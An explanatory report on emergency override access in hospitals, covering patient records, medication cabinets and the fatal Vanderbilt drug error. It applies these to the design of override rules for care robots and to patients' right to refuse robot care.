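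Hospitals added break-glass access because wrongly refusing access can kill a patient. Suppose an unconscious man arrives at night with a severe infection, and the only free doctor works in a department whose staff cannot open his record. If the record lists a penicillin allergy, the doctor may give him penicillin without knowing about it. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis (Hystad, 2014), contrasts the usual rule in health care, which is to allow access when in doubt, with the usual rule of denying it in railway signalling, air traffic control and nuclear plants.

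A system can also wrongly refuse users whose accounts lack the right role, or people whom a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina has pushed into jobs for which they have no permissions (Ferreira, 2010, *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*). Even paper records had an unofficial override. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that staff could walk into a medical records room and read anything, and risked punishment only if somebody saw them and became suspicious. A computer that logs each override gives the hospital more control.

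### One override, step by step

Ferreira's thesis describes how the university hospital in Porto set up its version. A 2005 Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information, so the hospital listed 11 doctors who may read genetic reports freely. Suppose a doctor not on the list clicks on a report about one of her patients.

When a user tries to open the report, the software warns her that it contains genetic information and that she is not authorised to read it. She can open it anyway, but only after choosing a reason from a list or typing her own. The software logs who she is, the time, the report and her reason. It also logs the attempt if she backs out. Once a week it emails the hospital's clinical board a list of these accesses and records whether somebody has read the email. The board can then ask her to justify the access, or discipline her.

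In other versions, the software immediately notifies a superior and ends the access after a set time, such as 30 minutes. Without a time limit, one emergency could leave the record permanently open to the person who used the override.

The working system came four years and four months after the law, and design and programming took only two of those months. The technical work will probably also be the quick part of setting up override rules for a hospital robot.

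### A third answer besides yes and no

The basic role model can only grant or deny a request. In *How to securely break into RBAC*, Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) added a third answer, "break-glass", which means the user has no access now but will get it if they choose to override. They called this BTG-RBAC, for break-the-glass role-based access control. In *Break the Glass policies*, a message to the computing standards group OASIS, David Chadwick compared it to a fire door, which people are not normally allowed to open but can open in an emergency if they are prepared to answer for it.

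For a permission p and a session s, the decision rule is:

- grant, if a role active in s has p outright, or has p on condition that the glass is broken and it is broken
- break-glass, if a role active in s has p on that condition, the glass is intact, and the role may break it
- deny, otherwise.

Any of these answers can come with obligations, which are actions the software must carry out, such as writing to a log. The policy below follows a sample in Ferreira's thesis, with invented job titles.

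| Role | May read the report | May break the glass | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneticist | Always | Not needed | None |
| Ward doctor | If the glass is broken | Yes | On breaking it: notify the manager, write to the log, restore the glass after 30 minutes |
| Ward nurse | If the glass is broken | No | On reading: write to the log |

At 2:05 a.m. the nurse requests the report, and the software returns "deny". At 2:10 the doctor requests it and gets "break-glass". She reads the warning and agrees, so the software marks the glass as broken, emails her manager and logs the override. When she requests the report again, the software returns "grant". At 2:20 the nurse tries again and can now read it too, and the software logs the access. At 2:40 the software restores the glass, and the original permissions apply again to everyone except the geneticist.

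The hospital chooses how much access one override gives. The override can let one role read one report, or it can apply to everybody who has a conditional permission for that report. Ferreira and Lenzini object that people with the same role could then use a colleague's override without any obligations of their own, which invites abuse. In their version, an override does not stay in force, and each user has to override for themselves.

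With break-glass access, a doctor takes a permission on her own judgment instead of having somebody else delegate it to her, although the hospital must have allowed her role to do so beforehand. Ferreira and Lenzini point out that a substitute doctor with a standing right to break the glass could misuse it before the regular doctor had left. Delegation suits planned absences better because the substitute gets the permission only when somebody hands it over.

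### How often staff override, and who checks

In Porto, doctors outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 1,010 times in the first eight months. After seeing a warning, they went ahead 562 times and gave up 448 times. Before the warning existed, every such attempt had succeeded. Ferreira takes the drop as a sign that the warning filters out unjustified access, and some of the abandoned attempts surely came from curiosity or a wrong click. But in 404 of the 448 cases the doctor just closed the window, so nobody knows whether they needed the report. A warning can also deter people who have good reasons for access. Hystad cites a Norwegian study in which 14.7% of respondents agreed, at least slightly, that they had not read something they professionally should have read because they were thinking of the log.

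Doctors in Porto often gave reasons other than an emergency for overriding the permissions. The most common choice, used 232 times, was a ready-made sentence about urgency, which Ferreira thought needed more detail. Doctors typed their own reason another 184 times, including 44 in which they said they were the patient's doctor and 30 in which they said they had ordered the test. Under the hospital's rules, only the authorised group could order genetic tests. Either the hospital should have refused those 30 orders, or it should have let the doctors read the results without an override.

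Norwegian hospitals had the same problem on a much larger scale. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed a hospital's access logs and found that overrides were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports, probably from the same study, that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users had done so.

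A later count, reported by Hystad, covered eight hospitals in central Norway that had one override for unforeseen but ordinary needs and another for emergencies. In one month, staff used the ordinary override 54,096 times, or for 17% of all the records they opened, and the emergency one 67 times. A manager could read the 67 emergency explanations in an afternoon, but nobody will read all 54,096 of the others, and many would not be worth reading. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the staff who overrode most often did not deliberately choose the reason they gave. Of 17 heavy users interviewed there, about half found the override irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

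Checking can fail even when there are few cases to check. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that central logs showed had used emergency access to the national health record in 2022. *My Health Record Emergency Access* reports that 65% of respondents said no such access had happened. Only 28% made a record each time, and under 13% reviewed their access logs. Almost half of the 89 with a written policy on keeping these records did not keep them.

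The survey found less evidence of outright misuse. Only 14 respondents gave no lawful reason for using emergency access. However, 65 said they used it when the patient had consented, which is lawful but not the function's intended purpose. The regulator suspects underreporting because organisations that do not know they have used an override cannot explain why they used it.

Some American hospitals add to the number of overrides by requiring one for the records of all their own employees and their families. The American Medical Association (AMA) argues against this in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*. Federal privacy rules do not require it, and the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients, so the AMA would apply the restriction only for employees who ask for it. That is sensible if employees know they can ask. The AMA also says the extra step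 is for people outside the patient's care team, so much of the burden on treating clinicians may come from outdated lists of team members.

### Opening only what the emergency needs

An override usually opens the whole record, including parts unrelated to the emergency. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a narrower override. The clinician identifies the patient by a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and sends monitor readings, such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, instead of asking for a particular document.

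The software checks the readings against fixed criteria to produce a set S of current emergencies, which might contain only hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. A prepared list E pairs each emergency with the labels of the past episodes that matter for it. The labels the clinician may see are then:

L = all labels l for which some emergency s in S has (s, l) ∈ E

An outside authority signs a time-limited token that names the clinician, the patient and the permitted labels. The database releases only episodes with those labels, and the system logs the use of the token. This process ignores the patient's earlier consent choices, so a restriction she set years ago cannot block the doctor or protect any episode with a permitted label.

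Muslim and Grégoire tested the idea on invented records and six emergencies. From a record of 500 items, the software released 110 for trauma and 35 for low blood sugar. From a record of 1,000 items, it released 45 for low blood sugar. Across all tests, it withheld between 78% and 95.5% of the record.

Those percentages measure privacy and are very weak evidence about safety, because no clinician judged whether the right items were released. If a man bleeding after a car crash takes a blood thinner, and the record mentions it only under an old stroke, the doctor will miss it unless somebody has paired trauma with stroke. The method also depends on working monitors and on somebody having listed the emergency in advance. A hospital would want ordinary break-glass access as a fallback.

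### Why a robot needs a different override

Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020) come closest to the robot's case in *Controlled BTG*, which covers connected medical devices, where access by the wrong person can physically harm a patient. They object that break-glass systems mostly offer either unrestricted access or none, and they write the override into the ordinary access rules so that a hospital can limit it. They prove that a sample set of rules does what its writers intended, which is useful but does not show that the rules are safe for someone attached to the device.

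The case for generous overrides is weaker for most robot tasks than for patient records. A doctor who cannot open a record may have no other way to learn about an allergy. If a robot refuses to fetch a blanket or lift a patient, staff can often do it by hand or find a colleague with permission. A wrongly permitted movement is also harder to undo, so a robot should usually not start one if there is doubt about whether it is permitted.

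When a robot is holding somebody or has pinned them against a wall, staff may have no way to help except by operating it. Blocking their commands is then as dangerous as locking them out of a patient's record. The hospital therefore needs separate rules for stopping a robot, freeing a person from it, and ordering it to do something new.

### Stopping the robot and releasing a trapped patient

Anyone should be able to use the emergency stop, as with the "stop" command in the permission table, and they should not have to give a reason. The original Porto design froze the screen until the user chose a reason, which makes no sense when a robot is rolling towards a patient's foot. A needless stop normally delays things by a few minutes, and staff can ask about it afterwards. Starting again should require the usual permission, so that a visitor who stops a walk cannot also resume it.

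Stopping is dangerous when the robot is carrying someone. Suppose a robot is moving a man from his bed to a chair in a sling. His daughter sees his arm catch on the bed rail and presses stop. She is right to stop it, but now he is left hanging, and he may slide down or struggle to breathe. The robot must keep holding his weight and call staff at once. It shouldn't finish the transfer by itself, because his arm is still caught.

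A person still held by a stopped robot needs an emergency release, a single prepared movement that frees them. For a patient in a sling, it would lower them slowly onto the nearest safe surface. For someone pinned against a wall, it would back the robot away or let them push it off. A release is riskier than a stop because it moves the patient, so whoever uses it should be next to the patient, free any trapped arm first and check what is underneath. The movement should continue only while they hold the button down.

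Any member of staff should be able to do this, even one who has no part in the man's care. The nurse from another ward who isn't allowed to ask the robot where a patient is should certainly be able to lower him. It is harder to say whether his daughter should, because she might not notice that his arm is still caught. But in a care home at night, the only care worker may be two floors away. If nobody answers the robot's call within perhaps 30 seconds, it seems better to let her lower him, with spoken instructions, than to leave him hanging. Somebody who is pinned should be able to use the release themselves without waiting.

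The release also has to work without a login or a network connection, and preferably without mains power, since a power cut could be what left him suspended.

### Ordering a new action in an emergency

The robot needs something like break-glass access only here. Suppose the woman with the new hip collapses in the corridor, and the first person to reach her is a nurse from the next ward who has no authority over this robot. He might want it to bring a defibrillator, lift her back into bed, or fetch a drug that nobody has ordered.

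The robot can bring the defibrillator on his word alone, with a review afterwards, because a mistake would leave another ward without one for a few minutes. Before lifting her, the robot should wait for a second clinician at her side to agree, since she may have broken the hip again and staff can treat her on the floor in the meantime. If staff need to move her at once, for example because of a fire, one clinician's authorization should be enough. The drug needs a prescriber's agreement, by phone if necessary, and the robot should only carry it to a nurse. Taking it from the medication cabinet may involve a separate override. The manufacturer's weight limit still applies in an emergency.

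Some details of the record systems would need to change for robots. As with permissions that end with a shift, a 30-minute limit should not stop a lift before the patient is safe. The override should also apply to only one person, as in Ferreira and Lenzini's version. Otherwise, after a nurse used it, the next person to come past could also make the robot lift. Matching access to the emergency, as Muslim and Grégoire suggest, would also help. For example, a cardiac arrest alarm could let all staff send for the defibrillator without letting any of them change a dose.

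Ferreira and Lenzini also mention earlier work that permits an override only when nobody who normally has the permission is present. This would suit lifts, provided that the robot calls those people to check rather than relying on a rota. A nurse listed on the rota may be busy helping another patient in the bathroom.

Managers should be able to read every emergency command within a day or so, which is realistic only if there are few commands to read. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log pointed to needs that the hospital could meet without overrides. If night staff keep declaring emergencies so that the robot will bring clean sheets, the hospital should give them permission to ask for sheets.

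## What harm has followed from overriding medication cabinets?

The best-documented death after a medication cabinet override happened in December 2017, when a nurse at a Tennessee hospital took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead of a sedative. Nobody knows how many other patients have been injured by overrides, because American hospitals do not have to report most drug mix-ups, as Kelman (2022) notes in *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*.

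An automated dispensing cabinet is a computer-controlled cabinet that stores drugs on a ward and opens its drawers to authorised staff. Hospitals have used them since the 1990s, and a survey cited by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found them in 97.1% of American general and children's hospitals. They are a closer guide to robots than patient records are, because a cabinet releases a physical object that can kill someone within minutes, while break-glass access to a record releases information.

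The cabinets generally seem to make care safer. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 papers in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*. In one, an Australian emergency department made fewer errors in selecting and preparing drugs after it installed cabinets, with the rate falling from 1.96% to 0.69%. Overriding a cabinet gives up part of that protection.

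### What an override skips

In a normal withdrawal, a doctor enters an order, and a pharmacist checks it for allergies, unsafe doses and drug interactions. Once the pharmacist approves the order, the drug appears in the patient's profile on the cabinet. The nurse signs in, selects the patient, picks the drug from that patient's list and takes it from the drawer that opens. The cabinet records the removal under the patient's name. VA OIG's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a national review by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes this process. In the department's hospitals, staff members' roles determine what they can open.

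An override lets the nurse take certain drugs that are not yet in the patient's profile. This skips the pharmacist's review, which makes sense if the patient would come to harm while waiting. It also makes it easier to take a drug that nobody ordered by mistake, because the nurse chooses from a much longer list than the few drugs approved for that patient.

### The death at Vanderbilt

Federal inspectors investigated the Tennessee death, and ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event* describes their findings. ISMP, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, is an American nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors.

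Charlene Murphey, 75, was in intensive care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with bleeding in her brain. Her physician had just ordered her move to a less intensive unit when staff took her to radiology for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so the physician ordered a small dose of the sedative Versed, the brand name for midazolam. The radiology nurse was uncomfortable giving it, and Murphey's own nurse was covering a colleague's patients, so Murphey's nurse sent RaDonda Vaught. Vaught was helping out across the unit, training a new nurse and on her way to a task in the emergency department.

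At the cabinet, Vaught opened Murphey's profile and typed "VE". Nothing came up, because the cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed a setting. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The screen showed a red-box warning that the drug should have an urgent order, but the drawer opened anyway. The hospital listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but had set no specific precaution for removing it by override.

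Versed is a liquid and vecuronium comes as a powder. Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial round to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. She also missed or misunderstood a warning on top of the vial that it held a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left for the emergency department.

Nobody checked Murphey's breathing. A technician looked at her occasionally through a camera that was not sharp enough to show whether her chest was moving, and assumed from her closed eyes that she was resting. After 25 to 30 minutes, a transporter noticed that she was unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she had signs of brain damage from lack of oxygen, and she died the next day after doctors withdrew life support. The mistake was discovered when Vaught handed the leftover drug to Murphey's nurse, who saw what it was.

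The override was probably unnecessary. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Workers Worst Fear* (2022), Versed was ordered at 2:47 p.m., a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and Vaught took vecuronium from the cabinet at 2:59. Versed was apparently already available in the patient's profile under its generic name, "midazolam", so Vaught used an emergency function to get around a naming problem.

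### One careless nurse, or a hospital that overrode every day?

In March 2022 a Nashville jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. In May the judge gave her three years' probation and no prison time, and said the conviction would be expunged if she completed probation, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. She had already lost her nursing licence.

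Prosecutors treated the override itself as reckless, because it gave Vaught access to drugs that nobody had prescribed for Murphey. According to court documents reported by KFF Health News, she overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups. A nurse consultant testified that Vaught fell below the standard of care when she failed to read the drug's name, missed the red warning label and left the patient, according to Advisory Board (2022). These failures came after the drawer had opened, and no fault in the cabinet explains them.

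The defence argued that overrides were ordinary. Vaught had told the state nursing board that an upgrade to the hospital's records system was causing delays, and that the hospital told nurses to use overrides to get round them. She told the board that nurses could not even get a bag of fluids without an override. She said Murphey's care alone had taken at least 20 overrides in three days, LAist reported.

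Much of this evidence, though not all, comes from the defendant. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution also described delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and said nurses could use overrides to avoid them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. In KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*, the hospital's medication safety officer is reported as testifying that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before the death. Even if that is true, it may not help the prosecution much, since nurses used to overriding a cabinet every day may continue after the software improves.

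Routine use of overrides would explain why Vaught used one, but not why she failed to read the vial. The case for changing the cabinets does not depend on excusing her, however. Kelman found at least seven other incidents after her arrest in 2019 in which hospital staff searched with three letters or fewer, took out the wrong drug, and gave it or nearly gave it to a patient. One, reported within weeks of the arrest, involved the same two drugs. These staff were probably not all unusually careless.

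Vanderbilt's conduct is a reason to distrust low counts of such harm. The hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. Regulators learned about the drug from an anonymous tip.

### How many overrides are unnecessary?

Jung and colleagues give no overall rate of overrides, so the most useful figures come from single hospitals. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) compared when staff in a children's emergency department gave each overridden drug with when a pharmacist approved the order. About 27% of the overrides saved no time, because the approval arrived soon enough anyway. Some of those overrides were still reasonable, since a nurse at the cabinet cannot know how quickly the pharmacist will answer, and the other 73% were not necessarily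 urgent.

Most of the causes that Jung and colleagues collected are mundane. Nurses override the cabinet because there is a queue, because doctors enter prescriptions late, or because nobody has made clear which overrides the hospital allows.

Error reports show which drugs are involved, but not how often overrides cause harm. Of 583 events involving overrides that Pennsylvania hospitals reported in 2013 and 2014, 154 involved at least one high-alert drug. These events include overrides of prescribing and barcode software as well as cabinets.

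Hospitals can limit which drugs staff may override for. ISMP recommends allowing overrides for only a few kinds, such as antidotes, life-saving drugs and relief for acute pain. Methodist Health System, an American hospital group, also lists accepted reasons, including seizure, severe pain and anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction), according to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System*. Vecuronium is harder to restrict because doctors sometimes need it immediately to insert a breathing tube. ISMP recommends keeping it in a sealed kit or a pocket with a locked lid, and having a second practitioner check certain drugs at the cabinet.

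In one study that Jung and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists reorganised their override policy. The list of approved drugs grew from 80 to 106, while the number of cabinet settings they had to maintain fell from 5,600 to 541. This made the list easier to keep accurate, but the figures do not measure whether staff made fewer errors.

A later check can catch a wrong drug even after an override. Many hospitals now require staff to scan barcodes on patients' wristbands wherever they give medicines, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*.

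### Typing five letters

If Vanderbilt's cabinet had required three letters, Vaught would probably have typed "VER", and vecuronium would not have appeared. Since 2019 ISMP has recommended that staff type at least five letters when searching for a drug by override. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added this option in 2020 but left it off by default. The other, BD, followed in 2022. Hospitals still had to configure the setting themselves, according to ISMP's 2024 *Call to Action*.

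Longer searches can delay treatment. Kelman describes nurses in emergency and operating rooms at the hospital group Ballad Health who struggled to spell tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot. A nurse near Atlanta could not find the anti-inflammatory Solu-Medrol for almost 20 minutes because she had left out the hyphen. She eventually took it from an unpowered cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. Her patient did not need the drug urgently.

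A children's hospital system in the Dallas area tested the rule before introducing it. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* reports that nurses in simulated withdrawals took 11 seconds on average, and 65% needed no help with spelling. The average is reassuring but gives little information about rare failures such as the missing hyphen, and the nurses were volunteers who were not treating a patient at the time. The test also did not measure how many wrong-drug withdrawals the rule prevented. The hospital exempted its anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and open only to anaesthesia staff.

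Five letters will not separate every pair of drugs either. Hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine share their first seven. ISMP cites a 2024 study of lists of high-alert drugs, in which the greatest overlap between names in a list was most often six letters. Since these were the most similar pairs, a five-letter rule could still prevent most mix-ups. ISMP now wants cabinets to require users to enter letters until only one drug matches and, if that drug is dangerous, to enter why the patient needs it.

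### Drugs with no patient's name attached

The Veterans Affairs inspector general examined a related shortcut in the department's outpatient clinics, many of which use cabinets without patient profiles. Staff can take drugs from these cabinets before a pharmacist reviews the order. The cabinets prompt staff for a patient's details but do not check them, so staff can enter a made-up name such as "John Doe" or, on one brand, a code such as "Floor Charge".

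Staff used generic entries to remove high-risk drugs and related items from cabinets of that brand about 23,500 times in the six months to May 2024. From a sample of 148 removals, VA OIG estimated that hospitals could not trace 10,900 of the 23,500 (46%) to a patient. About 8,700 of the untraceable removals were of propofol, a sedative that nurses sometimes took out in bulk before a day's surgery. The untraceable drugs may still have gone to the right patients, and the review did not count injuries. Hospitals could account for all but one of the 40 removals of controlled drugs, such as opioids, in the sample.

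Written rules alone did not achieve much. Of 137 sets of local rules, 121 had no procedure for monitoring generic entries. The other 16 did, but the inspectors could confirm that only one of those hospitals was following it. Fifteen hospitals with this brand of cabinet had banned generic entries for controlled drugs, but staff at ten of them used the entries anyway.

Screen layout also affected how often staff used the generic code. Nurses at one hospital said they often chose it because it was listed first, above the patients' names. After another hospital moved it to the bottom of the list, staff there used it less.

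One pharmacy chief tried to get staff to stop using generic entries but had no authority over the nurses and doctors who used them. The chief took the problem to the hospital's leaders. The hospital then connected the cabinets to its pharmacy system, so that patients' names appeared on the cabinets' screens when the patients checked in. It also listed the drugs that staff could still remove under a generic entry, and monitored those removals more closely. The chief reported that generic entries fell from 30% of removals to 4%. Because the hospital made these changes together, nobody can tell which mattered most, but having the right name on the screen probably helped a great deal.

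### What hospitals could do differently with robots

People stop reading a warning that they see every day. If Vaught was right about the bags of fluid, she had probably clicked past the red box many times for harmless items. Doctors often override warnings in prescribing software too, as Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. A robot should therefore fetch towels without showing a warning. Before lifting someone, it could ask a question that the nurse can answer only by looking at the patient, such as whether both her arms are inside the sling. ISMP suggests a similar check for paralysing drugs, with a screen where staff must give the purpose and confirm that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. Some cabinets may be unable to withhold the drug after a wrong answer, according to ISMP, but a robot should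 be able to stay still.

An override also needs a reason tied to the patient. The patient's name is not enough, because Vaught had the right patient and checked her identity. If the cabinet had required a reason for giving Murphey vecuronium, the only sensible answers would have involved a breathing tube, and Vaught might have realised her mistake. For a robot lift, "urgent" would be a poor reason, while "she has fallen and the room is filling with smoke" would let a colleague know what to check. Staff will choose "general ward task" if it is at the top of the robot's screen, so the screen should not offer that option for moving a person or carrying a drug.

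Removing overrides altogether would delay urgent care. The Vaught trial had some of that effect even though the cabinets didn't change. One travel nurse told KFF Health News that she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if her patients had to wait. Staff should be able to give a robot emergency commands without typing or spelling anything. Hospitals should also time staff using any new check in realistic drills, and look at the slowest attempts as well as the average. Wards will still need a hand-operated hoist and an ordinary trolley for times when a small input error stops a nurse from using the robot.

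As with patient records, frequent overrides can point to badly designed permissions. If one patient really needed 20 overrides in three days, some of them for fluids, the cabinet was probably blocking ordinary care. ISMP recommends checking overrides daily and reviewing the totals each month by drug, user and location. A hospital could do the same for each robot command, which would help it tell a badly designed permission from one nurse who needs training or has sicker patients. The count could fall simply because nurses are afraid to override, so the hospital would also need to record how long patients waited.

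## Can a patient refuse what staff have ordered a robot to do?

A patient can refuse if she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate that particular decision when she has to make it. Neither a physician's order nor an override counts as the patient's consent, so a woman with a new hip may send away a robot meant to help her walk, even if the walk would do her good. Mental health law allows some exceptions, such as treating a detained patient for a mental disorder without consent.

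### When does a refusal count?

In England and Wales, section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do any one of four things:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision
2. retain that information
3. use or weigh it in making the decision
4. communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means.

Staff must explain the choice in a way that suits her before they conclude that she cannot understand it. To decide about the walk, she needs to understand roughly what it is for and what might happen if she stays in bed, and to remember this long enough to choose. She does not have to choose what the nurse would choose.

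Under section 2, as reproduced in vLex's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody can establish a lack of capacity from a person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour alone, so a diagnosis is not enough. Capacity also varies with the time and the type of decision, according to the charity Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The woman might be able to refuse a walk on Tuesday afternoon but be too confused to do so that night, or she might be unable to choose between two operations at either time. A robot's settings therefore should not permanently label her as lacking capacity.

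The closest American equivalent is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model law that has no force until a state enacts it. Under it, someone can likewise lack capacity for one decision and have it for others. Utah's version of the capacity test, in Utah Code's *75A-9-102. Capacity* (2025), took effect in January 2026. To have capacity under that test, a person must be willing and able to communicate a decision, with help if needed, and must understand its nature and consequences.

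Most states have not yet adopted the model. Utah was the second to adopt it, after Delaware, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Oklahoma has also enacted a Uniform Health Care Decisions Act, according to the blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (May 2026).

### When somebody else decides

Under the American model law, the surrogate for a patient who lacks capacity can be an agent she appointed earlier, a relative or other close person authorised by default, or a guardian authorised by a court. In England, relatives have no automatic power to decide. Unless the patient has appointed an attorney or a court has appointed a deputy, staff generally decide in her best interests, taking account of her wishes, feelings and values and consulting the people close to her.

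A patient can also refuse a treatment in advance, while she still has capacity. In England, a valid advance decision binds staff if it covers the situation that has arisen. It does not apply to basic care such as washing, so a statement like "No robot may ever wash me" would probably count as a wish that staff must weigh rather than a binding refusal.

English law also limits when staff may restrain someone who lacks capacity. They must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to how likely and serious that harm is. Using force to do something a person resists counts as restraint, so a robot that lifted a man while he was pushing it away would be restraining him, even if it moved gently.

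Covert medication means hiding a drug, such as a crushed tablet in a yoghurt, to avoid a struggle. Staff may not give a drug this way to a patient who has capacity and has refused it. For a patient without capacity, they should first agree on it as a best-interests decision, normally with the prescriber, a pharmacist and the family. A robot that delivers breakfast could also hand the yoghurt to the wrong resident.

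In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court changed British law on confining people who lack capacity. It rejected the test, used since 2014, that such people were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. Under the health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), staff must weigh several factors, including whether the person objects. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still validly accept her arrangements if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding and can express a view. Pushing staff away during care can be an objection, and covertly medicating someone who objects to the drug also points to one. According to the guidance, compliance does not automatically mean consent.

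The judgment alarmed disability charities, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*. People who met the old test got two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court, and far fewer people are likely to get these safeguards now. The judgment concerns confinement, so it does not decide whether staff may lift a particular man on a given morning. But with fewer outsiders checking, a robot's record that he has pushed it away nine mornings in a row could be important evidence that he objects.

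Some computer systems treat incapacity much more crudely. Rivera (2020), in *Formal Verification of Access Control Model for My Health Record System*, built a mathematical model of the rules of Australia's national health record. Once a record has an authorised representative, such as someone acting for an adult who cannot make their own decisions, the representative has full control of it and the owner "loses all control over it".

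The proof shows that the model applies this rule consistently, not that the rule is fair. A man who cannot manage his medical records may still know that he does not want to be lifted. If a robot used the same rule, it would no longer obey him when he said "stop" once his daughter was registered as his representative. Rivera's model also includes nominated representatives, whom the owner can add, restrict and remove while keeping his own control, and this arrangement would suit a robot better.

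### Refusing a touch and asking for a service

Refusing care only requires other people to leave the patient's body alone, whereas a request takes somebody's time, skill or supplies, which other patients may need. A physician may also have good reasons to turn a request down. A patient may therefore decline an antibiotic but cannot insist on one that would not help her. Similarly, she can send a robot away from her bed, but this does not give her the authority to send it to the pharmacy. A resident who wants a robot to fetch forbidden cigarettes is making a request, so his right to refuse care does not apply.

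A resident may refuse a robot and ask for a person at the same time. If she says, "I want a person to lift me, not that thing", the robot must stop, but whether a person comes depends on who is on duty. If nobody is free, the home has respected her refusal but left her with a miserable choice between staying in bed and accepting the robot. That is a good reason to keep enough staff for residents who dislike robots, but it doesn't entitle the home to lift her with the robot anyway.

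A robot that keeps moving a patient after she says no harms her dignity, even if it sets her down gently in the right chair, because it moves her as it would a mattress, regardless of her objection. She may also learn that objecting is pointless and stop telling anyone when something hurts.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, give another reason why the damage can continue after the lift is over. Lifting moves a body safely from bed to wheelchair, but it is also a moment when a vulnerable patient learns whether to trust her carer. Later care depends on that trust, because she has to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine. They would let a robot do the part of the work that is only a means to a result. On this view, the robot could supply the strength while a carer asks whether the patient is ready.

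### What people think of a robot that uses force

The most detailed evidence on forced care by robots comes mainly from Finland and concerns medicine. For the field study in Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues' *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 80 on average, in nine care homes and read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force.

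The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many residents thought so hard about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some felt a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many said they could at least ask a human for her reasons, and one 73-year-old woman pointed out that a nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. A few residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and "supposed they would get used to anything". Their milder reaction is not reassuring, because a lifting robot would handle these residents most often.

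Four experiments followed, with 2,150 participants according to the abstract, although the samples analysed add up to 1,883. Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035. A chief physician tells a nurse that a patient in involuntary treatment must take a medicine, and the patient refuses. The nurse is either a woman, who has learned from experience that the drug is not essential, or a robot, which has this information in its database. The nurse then either forces the patient to take the drug or disobeys the physician. Participants rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7 on ten statements, for example that it was "morally right" or "inhumane".

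In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, participants rated forced medication about one point lower when the robot did it than when the human did. They rated the human and the robot about equally for respecting the refusal. The other three experiments tested whether something else explained the difference.

| What the researchers varied | People | Ratings of forced medication |
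|---|---|---|
| Competence: the nurse works well or keeps making mistakes | 981 | Robot 0.58 points below human if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Outcome: the patient is unchanged the next day or dies of a sudden illness | 267 | Robot 0.56 points below human if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| Chain of command: the order comes from a human doctor or an AI | 500 | Robot below human again, and no worse when the doctor was an AI too |

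People therefore had some reason to object to the robot's use of force besides thinking it was clumsy or blaming it for a bad outcome. Respecting the refusal was also more popular when the order came from an AI doctor.

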